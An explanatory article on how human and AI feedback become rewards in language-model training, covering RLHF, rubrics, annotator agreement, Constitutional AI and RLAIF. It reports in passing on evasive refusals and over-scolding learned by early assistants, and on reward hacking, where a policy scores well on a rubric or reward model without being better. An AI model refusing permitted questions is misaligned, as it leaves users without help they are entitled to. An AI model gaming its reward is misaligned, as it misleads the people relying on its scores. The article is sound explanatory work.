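# Human and AI feedback in training AI systems: who sets the criteria for reward and who applies them

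## How training turns a judgement into a reward

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns in two phases. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. It gains knowledge this way but does not learn to answer as an assistant would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a model fresh from pretraining completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continuing with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. The second phase, post-training, turns such a model into an assistant, and much of it works by reward. The model produces an output, the output receives a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high numbers become more likely.

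A reward is a number derived from a judgement of a model's output. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs. The evaluator, which judges those outputs, can be a person or another model. People disagree about which it should be, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a judgement becomes a reward.

### Four jobs behind one number

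The terms "human feedback" and "AI feedback" do not distinguish between four jobs that different parties can do. Someone writes the criteria for a good or bad output. Someone judges particular outputs against those criteria. A procedure combines the judgements into a single number. Ideally, someone also checks the evaluators.

Two training projects divide the work of setting and applying criteria very differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that became the standard example of human feedback. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions and used other models to evaluate it.

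| Job | Ouyang and colleagues | Gunjal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Researchers, in written instructions, with annotators' own judgement filling the gaps | Two OpenAI models, working from reference answers |
| Applying them | About 40 contractors | A smaller OpenAI model |
| Combining the verdicts | A model trained on the contractors' rankings | A weighted sum, or one overall rating from the judging model |
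| Checking the evaluators | Agreement among annotators, and a second group who had supplied no training data | How often the judging model preferred answers that medical practitioners had approved to altered versions of them |

Both columns combine human and AI contributions. In the left-hand column, a model produces every reward the policy receives, and in the right-hand column, the researchers chose the weights for the sum.

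### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already answer questions to some extent. OpenAI produced such a model by training GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate example answers. Annotators, people whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs, had written many of these answers.

1. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt. InstructGPT's annotators saw between four and nine at a time.
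2. An annotator ranks them. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair yields a preference label, a record that an evaluator judged one of two outputs to be better.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score outputs. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out one number instead of text.
4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well.

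Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to compose an ideal one. This is a reason to ask annotators for comparisons instead of correct answers, since tone, tact and safety are hard to pin down in a single correct response.

Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 more that had no human labels, using the reward model in place of the contractors. To test how well it replaced them, they split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same hiring process. If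 a model supplies the labels in the second step, the method is called RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the rest of the cycle can stay the same.

A comparison is not a score, so the third step needs a rule connecting them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

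Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which implies that evaluators prefer the first output 73% of the time. Equal scores imply 50%, and a difference of 3 implies 95%. Training fits the scores to annotators' verdicts by minimising the total loss. The loss for each verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the first output and 1.31 if the annotator preferred the second.

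The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 imply the same 73%. A reward model can therefore learn that one answer beats another without learning whether either is any good. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, which Liu and colleagues say is false for most real data. A 73% preference might come from annotators who all slightly prefer the same answer, or from a majority and a minority who strongly disagree, and a single score per output does not distinguish the two cases.

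The last step needs a brake. The reward model is accurate, at best, for outputs resembling those it learned from, and a policy that wanders far enough can find outputs that score well without being better, which is reward hacking. So the policy maximises the average of the score minus a penalty for drift:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the probability that the policy gives to that output and π_ref the probability that the model gave it before this stage began. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely to produce some output. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.9.

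*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that removes the separate reward model. The best policy under this penalised objective already implies a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of that same probability ratio, plus a term that cancels in comparisons between two outputs for the same prompt. Training can therefore adjust the policy directly on the preference labels, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, without reinforcement learning.

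### Written criteria and the arithmetic of a rubric

Preference labels leave much of the annotator's standard unstated. A rubric writes the standard out as a list of weighted criteria, usually for a single prompt. Lambert gives an example for a user who wants five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria range from whether the answer lists exactly five artefacts to whether it conveys intrigue, and the rubric classes both as hard rules.

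An AI evaluator, meaning a language model with a prompt or training for judging outputs, marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Imagine a question about sudden chest pain with one criterion of each kind: the answer sends the reader to emergency care (1.0), lists further warning signs (0.7) and uses plain language (0.3). An answer that meets the first and third earns 1.3/2.0 = 0.65.

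Under this sum, an answer that sends the reader to emergency care but does nothing else right earns 0.5, the same as one that lists the warning signs in plain prose but never mentions emergency care. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, meaning that a policy can miss the criterion that matters and make up the lost reward on easier ones. One remedy is to bundle criteria so that the output earns credit only if it meets all of them. The evaluator still checks the same criteria, but its verdicts are combined differently.

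The reward also depends on how the formula penalises faults. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds credit for each fault an output avoids, while the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts credit for each fault it contains. If a rubric lists one virtue and one fault of equal weight, an empty answer that shows neither earns 0.5 under the first formula and 0 under the second, even though the verdicts are identical.

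*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence when evaluators give graded scores. If meeting one criterion raises an evaluator's score from 0.1 to 0.9, but meeting another raises it only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first has four times as much influence, whatever the rubric's author intended.

Developers can also give the AI evaluator the whole list of criteria and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way and found fixed weights more brittle. But the evaluator then also combines the criteria, and nobody can tell how much each one counted.

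### How far evaluators agree

Checking the evaluators usually begins with raw agreement, the share of cases in which two of them reach the same verdict. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Whether that is good depends on what guessing would achieve, and two people tossing coins over a two-way choice agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the commonest correction, subtracts this:

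$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

with p_o the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. For 73% agreement and 50% by chance, kappa is 0.23/0.50 = 0.46. The annotators covered a bit less than half the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can drastically lower measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI evaluators in medicine, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checking the same annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067.

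That second pair of numbers is correct, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose two evaluators each read 100 items and mark four as wrong, with no overlap between their choices. They agree on 92 items. Because both mark nearly everything "correct", chance alone would produce slightly more agreement than that, so kappa is just below zero. The experts in the study faced the same imbalance, and the researchers prefer an adjusted kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.853. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests AI evaluators on rule-breaking by coding agents, likewise attributes most of its negative kappas to violations that almost never occurred.

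The choice between kappa and raw agreement for a rare label depends on what the verdicts are for. If the reward is supposed to catch the occasional dangerous answer, evaluators need to agree on which answers are dangerous. Raw agreement can be high even when they don't, because they agree on all the other answers. Neither measure shows that the evaluators are right, since they can share a mistake.

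### Where a program can settle the matter

Little of this matters for some tasks, because a program can check the answer. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program can extract its final answer, compare it with 77 and return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Lambert's three tests for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers check that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. In formal mathematics, a proof checker verifies every step. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Gunjal and colleagues note that it amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion.

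A program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible. When a test or a proof checker can determine whether an answer is correct, the choice of evaluator matters much less, because a careful person and a capable model should both reach the same result as the program, only more slowly.

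Somebody still chooses what to check. A function that only stores the three expected values would pass the three Fibonacci tests. Developers also usually want more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to verify an answer does not determine what to reward or by how much, since style, consistency and length may matter too.

A single task can include some criteria that a program can check and others that it can't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) assigns each criterion in its rubrics to either a program or an AI evaluator, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds scores from code to scores from a rubric and an overall rating. In the museum example, a program could count the artefacts but couldn't judge whether they are intriguing.

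People disagree about who should judge the part of a reward that no program can compute. Some think humans should, because the reward is meant to capture what people want and any other evaluator is guessing at it. Others favour AI evaluators because they can apply written criteria to far more outputs than annotators could read, and do so more consistently. Advocates of peer evaluation would have groups of models assess one another's work, expecting several evaluators with different blind spots to catch errors that a single one would miss. Advocates of joint assessment would use both human and AI judgements in the reward or in checking it, so that each compensates for the other's weaknesses.

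## The case for human evaluators

People can often recognise good work even when they can't specify what makes it good. Most readers can tell a tactful letter of condolence from a clumsy one, but few could write a rule for doing so. Lambert says that developers collect preference labels because nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer. Advocates of human evaluators add that an assistant exists to serve people, so their judgement is part of what defines its success. They also argue that an AI evaluator has no standard to apply until people supply one.

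### A backflip nobody had to define

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training on tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One task was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An evaluator watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy was still training. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

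The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, so that experiment doesn't show what outsiders can teach. To test this, they used tasks that already had a programmed reward, hid the reward from the policy, and hired contractors to do most of the judging. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as policies trained on the programmed reward. Human comparisons were usually slightly less effective than comparisons computed from the programmed reward, and at worst half as efficient.

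Human feedback was more useful than the programmed reward for training a walking robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, but the programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright.

Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert the policy never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. People can only recognise good work if they can see enough of it, and a related limit applies to reward models. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that Hopper learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons, but only with a reward model that took in the whole sequence of movement. A model that scored each moment separately could not count the rotations.

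### What InstructGPT's annotators were for

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a general-purpose language model, whose good behavior is much harder to define than a backflip. To choose annotators, they asked candidates to flag sensitive text, rank outputs, write answers to delicate prompts, and say which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of about 6 out of 7 on the written answers. Candidates whose judgments differed greatly from those of OpenAI's staff were therefore unlikely to be hired.

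The instructions said that outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless. Annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers said they really cared about. For borderline cases, the final instructions told annotators to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

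Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A second group, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they were hired through the same suppliers, so their agreement is modest evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

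Annotators preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time to two models trained on public collections of language tasks, which favour tasks that a program can score easily. Ouyang and colleagues think one reason is that easily scored tasks such as classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

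### Why the verdict should belong to people

The right answer to some requests depends on who is asking. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of people telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One user wants a reply that affirms their faith, and another wants a secular one. An evaluator who has never met either of them can guess which reply will help, but the guess is correct only if the user agrees.

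This argument supports asking the person affected, rather than just any human. InstructGPT's annotators judged answers to prompts written by other people, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that the annotators may have misread what those people meant. The affected person's satisfaction is also only part of success, since a patient may be delighted with a reassuring answer that gets the dose wrong.

The remaining argument is that an AI evaluator's standard comes from human judgment. Zhang and colleagues used an evaluator built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort chatbot answers by the values they expressed. They first tested it on answers they had selected and labelled by hand, and it matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the kind of value. Without those labels, they could not have known how accurate it was. If an AI evaluator's verdict on whether a reply is comforting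 differs from nearly everyone's, it is hard to see what would make that verdict right.

But a standard can be based on human judgement without people judging every output. A few hundred careful human verdicts might be enough to check an automated evaluator that then scores millions of answers. The anchoring argument therefore supports a permanent role for people in training, but possibly a small one. The case for having people do most of the judging depends on the other two arguments.

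### Who the humans are now

*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes a shift during 2026 from rote labelling towards professional judgement. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) follows Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao asks models questions drawn from her own cases, phrased as either a patient or a doctor would put them, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers. Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics they have written after consulting others in their field, so the same people set the criteria and apply them.

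Chiao says that experience gives a doctor a "gut feeling" that goes beyond the patient's history and lab values. This is a clinician's version of the recognition argument, but she describes getting the feeling from sitting with a patient and looking them in the eye, which a doctor grading text can't do.

Developers pay for human evaluation because most professional work can't be tested by running it, as code can. 凤凰网's Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) gives financial analysis and advertising copy as examples. On one Mercor project it describes, several hundred contractors spent hours on each task, writing sample prompts, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal.

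The business has grown quickly. Gold quotes an estimate from PitchBook, a market research firm, of at least $17 billion for the whole industry, and says Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day. By September it was paying them over $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work, which also puts Mercor's network at more than 100,000 experts. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, about double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* puts Mercor's gross sales for the latest month at $250 million. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of gross sales, according to Sacra, an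 investment research firm. If that share still holds, the experts received $150 million to $175 million of that month's sales.

Pay varies widely. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Average pay is lower. Dagens PS gives an average of $111 an hour at Mercor and $31 for AI trainers in general, with simple tasks paying $12 to $25. Even within law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists advertised rates in early December 2026 from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

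The case for human evaluators depends on careful judgement, which high pay does not guarantee and the terms of the work can undermine. A communications specialist told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues were not paid for work that ran over. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to write their critiques.

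### Users choosing between two answers

Ordinary users judge outputs too, usually without pay. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks which is better, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and learns from the one a user selects. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. They don't have to guess what a stranger meant, as other annotators do. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and a developer can't check by slipping test questions into their conversations.

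Cai and Li's remedy is to draw the two answers from different models, one of them known to be stronger. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while careless ones should split evenly. If attentive users prefer model A's answers with probability μ, and η measures a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

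When μ, the probability that a fully attentive user picks A, is 0.7, a half-attentive user picks A 60% of the time and a careless one 50%. Training then uses only the labels of users whose estimated attentiveness, η, is high enough.

A person's choices alone don't determine both η and μ. Someone who picks A 60% of the time might be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. Their main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style looks just like a careless one, and the filter may discard their labels.

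### Experts for correctness, a cross-section for values

"Human feedback" covers questions that call for different people to answer them. Doctors should judge whether a dose is safe, since polling the public would only add noise. But a doctor's view on whether a chatbot should answer grief with religion counts for no more than anyone else's, because that is not a medical question.

Gold reports that Mercor hired writers from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. But people disagree about what is funny, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, concluded that the work needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place.

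In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought ratings of AI answers from a cross-section of people. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many on subjects they considered personal or controversial, and rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what a good answer was. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so later users can see whose preferences they are training on. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

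Recruiting a broad group of annotators is not enough if the answers they compare reflect a narrow range of values. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models, and the answers in English clustered so tightly around secular and individualist values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security. A religious annotator who sees four secular answers can only say which of them is best. Standard training methods failed to learn these differences in values even from PRISM's answers.

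Zhang and colleagues found a simple fix: they asked one model for four responses that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, with annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Collecting diverse preferences therefore requires both representative annotators and responses that reflect different values.

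### Is it only taste?

People in PRISM's survey largely agreed that accuracy matters, and differed most where it is reasonable to differ. Asked to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, they gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness averages between 86 and 89, with little spread. They split over whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and answers scattered across the scale. These results are evidence against the objection that people merely report what they like, and that this is a poor guide to what is good. Where a request really is a matter of taste, as the mourner's is, the reward should measure taste.

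Besides giving answers its judges preferred, InstructGPT made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, it did so 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The improvement came from human annotators, though their written examples may have contributed as well as their rankings, since InstructGPT learned from both.

InstructGPT's best-known bad habit is hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, so it doesn't look like a matter of the annotators' taste either.

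## The case for AI evaluators

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT learned to hedge from its annotators' instructions. If so, to correct this OpenAI would have had to rewrite the instructions and pay annotators to rank the outputs again. An AI evaluator can relabel the same outputs as soon as a developer edits its prompt.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had a similar problem with an early assistant. Its crowdworkers had compared answers for harmfulness, and because canned refusals are harmless, training on the workers' labels probably led the assistant to evade sensitive questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would engage with such questions and explain its objections. They gave new instructions to the crowdworkers who tested their models, but still trained the reward model for their RLHF assistant on the old labels.

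Written criteria are also easier to inspect than labels. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise their combined effect, even when a developer publishes them. A constitution is a written statement of general principles that a model applies when judging or revising outputs. It can be short enough to read in one sitting, so a critic can object to a particular sentence.

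AI evaluators can also be more consistent than a group of people. InstructGPT's contractors each interpreted the instructions in their own way and often disagreed, whereas a single model applies one interpretation to every output. If that interpretation is wrong, a developer who notices can correct it in one place. Models are fast enough to judge outputs during training, and cheap enough to label hundreds of thousands of them.

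Bai and colleagues also considered models that outperform people. Human annotators may be unable to judge such a model's work, but AI evaluators might improve along with the models they judge. This works only if the evaluator keeps pace with those models and still follows the goals its developers intended. Bai and colleagues also warn that automating judgement may obscure how decisions are made.

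Advocates of AI evaluators would still have people supply the standard, but as principles, leaving the individual verdicts to a model.

### Sixteen principles in place of harm labels

Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could judge answers. They wrote 438 pairs of answers in which one was clearly meant to be more helpful, honest or harmless, and asked models to pick it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, provided it reasoned in writing before choosing.

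They then set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. They started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful, so helpful that it would assist with almost anything. The first stage of Constitutional AI trains by imitation:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app for the purpose.
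2. The researchers' program draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the fault, and now advises against the idea.
4. The critique and rewriting repeat, four rounds in all, with a fresh draw each time. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

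The critique and revision process used 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised responses were generally less harmful than the originals. In the larger models, skipping the critique made almost no difference, so a model's critique may not explain its revision.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, the evaluator, receives both answers and a principle from a second set of 16, then answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. One principle asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers record the probability the evaluator assigns to each option, called a soft label, instead of only the winner.

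A soft label fits easily into the Bradley-Terry model. If the evaluator gives answer A a probability of p, the reward model's loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is smallest when the reward model also gives A a probability of p. A label of 0.99 pushes the two scores toward a gap of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 toward a gap of only 0.4, so a less confident verdict has less effect on the reward.

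Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the evaluator reasoned in writing first, it nearly always settled on one answer. This pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers' best remedy was to limit these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which preserved the evaluator's preference but removed most of its confidence.

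In the best-known example of AI feedback, the AI evaluator judged only harm, and people judged helpfulness. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 comparisons from the AI and 135,296 from people, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. People had also supplied the labels used to train the helpful model that the process started with.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished models found the constitutional models less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness, and the constitutional models almost never evaded a question. But this was not a fair comparison of human and AI judgement, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, and the RLHF model was trained on labels that predated those instructions. The result is better evidence that the criteria can be changed than that the AI evaluator's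 judgements are good.

When trained too much, the constitutional models scolded users or ended answers to most harmful prompts with assurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, which seemed to help. If the labels had come from people, the same correction would have required collecting new ones.

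### The same training with two sets of labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) directly compared training on human and AI feedback, which Constitutional AI had not done. The researchers, at Google, used three tasks that already had human preference labels: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue and giving harmless ones. For each task they trained one policy on the human labels and another on a model's labels for the same pairs of outputs. They built all the policies and reward models from the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, and used the largest version as the AI evaluator.

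The labelling prompt for summaries resembled the instructions a human annotator might get. It contained definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, a post with two summaries, and an instruction for the model to explain which was better. The researchers then added the explanation to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=", and read off the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next word.

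Because models sometimes rate an answer higher for its position, Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If the evaluator gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the soft label is 0.65. If the evaluator gives 0.7 to whichever summary comes first, A gets 0.7 and then 0.3, which average to 0.5, or no preference.

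Human evaluators, three per set, then ranked outputs from the finished policies without knowing which policy had produced which output.

| Share of comparisons won | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF against RLHF, adjusted for length | 47% | 50% |

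Neither unadjusted result in the head-to-head comparison differs significantly from an even split. Adjusting for length matters more in the comparison with the starting model. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than it did, and their win rates fall to 59% and 61% for outputs of equal length.

For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately. They judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. This is the experiment's clearest result in favor of AI labels, but the measure doesn't account for usefulness. A policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, yet Bai and colleagues had been trying to get rid of evasive refusals.

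Lee and colleagues tried adding AI labels to human ones only on summarization, and found no gain. A policy trained on both kinds of labels beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

The reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels, at 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% on helpful dialogue. Yet the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model performed similarly well. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is an unreliable guide to how well it will train a policy. A study showing lower agreement between a model and people therefore doesn't settle which would produce the better assistant.

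### How far the tie extends

Human and AI labels tied on short pieces of everyday text. Summarising a Reddit post takes no specialist knowledge, and the evaluator can see everything it needs in the prompt. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement once they adjusted for length. The experiment used PaLM 2 models, which date from 2023. Today's evaluators are far more capable, but so are the policies they judge, and the experiment doesn't show which change matters more.

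The evaluator's score on summaries probably overstates how often it agrees with people. It matched the human label on 78% of pairs, compared with the 73% to 77% agreement that earlier research had found among human annotators on that dataset. But Lee and colleagues tested the evaluator only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which were presumably easier. On a sample of the dialogue data, which they did not filter this way, the best prompts reached 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

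The human side of the experiment also relied partly on AI. To choose the final version of each policy, the researchers had a language model compare candidates with the starting model, then looked through a dozen examples themselves.

If AI labels do as well as human ones on such tasks, their other advantages make them the better choice. Lee and colleagues put their cost at less than a tenth of that of human labelling. They do not extend the conclusion to medicine, law or employment, where they regard trained human experts following strict policies as the gold standard, because a biased evaluator could pass its biases on to a model whose decisions seriously affect people's lives.

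### Scoring outputs during training

Both policies in the main experiment depended on a reward model. Its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's outputs drift from the data the reward model was trained on, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model would fix this, but the process is slow.

Their alternative, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. The AI evaluator reads each output as the policy produces it and rates it from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the single likeliest rating, the researchers weight every rating by its probability:

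$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

If the evaluator gives a summary a 20% chance of deserving a 6, 50% a 7 and 30% an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Mapped linearly onto a range from −1 to 1, that becomes a reward of about 0.36. The weighting preserves small differences because a slightly better summary might shift some probability from 7 to 8 without changing the most likely rating.

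Lee and colleagues tested how much the reward model had been hurting their results by doing two training runs on summaries, both with the smallest PaLM 2 as the evaluator. In one run the evaluator scored the summaries directly, and in the other a reward model trained on its judgements did the scoring. People preferred the summaries from the direct run 60% of the time, or 56% after adjustment for length. Direct scoring keeps a reward model from going stale during training, and it also avoids the information lost when a second model learns to imitate the evaluator.

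Without a reward model, the evaluator has to score every output the policy writes during training. With one, the evaluator is needed only once, to label the data, so a developer can use a much larger evaluator. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with people 78.0% of the time and the smallest only 62.7%. Although the smallest was not far above chance, people clearly preferred the policies it helped train to the starting model. Errors can cancel out over thousands of labels unless they consistently favour the same kind of answer.

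### When the evaluator and the policy are the same model

In the direct experiment on helpful dialogue, the evaluator and the starting policy were copies of the same model. After training on the evaluator's judgments, the policy gave answers that people preferred to the original's 66% of the time.

This may work because a model, like a human annotator, can recognise a better answer than it usually gives, and training then makes those better answers more common. The experiment is only limited evidence about models that reward themselves, since the evaluator stayed fixed while the policy learned. Lee and colleagues didn't replace the evaluator with the improved policy and train again, so they can't say whether the gains would continue or the model's mistakes would compound.

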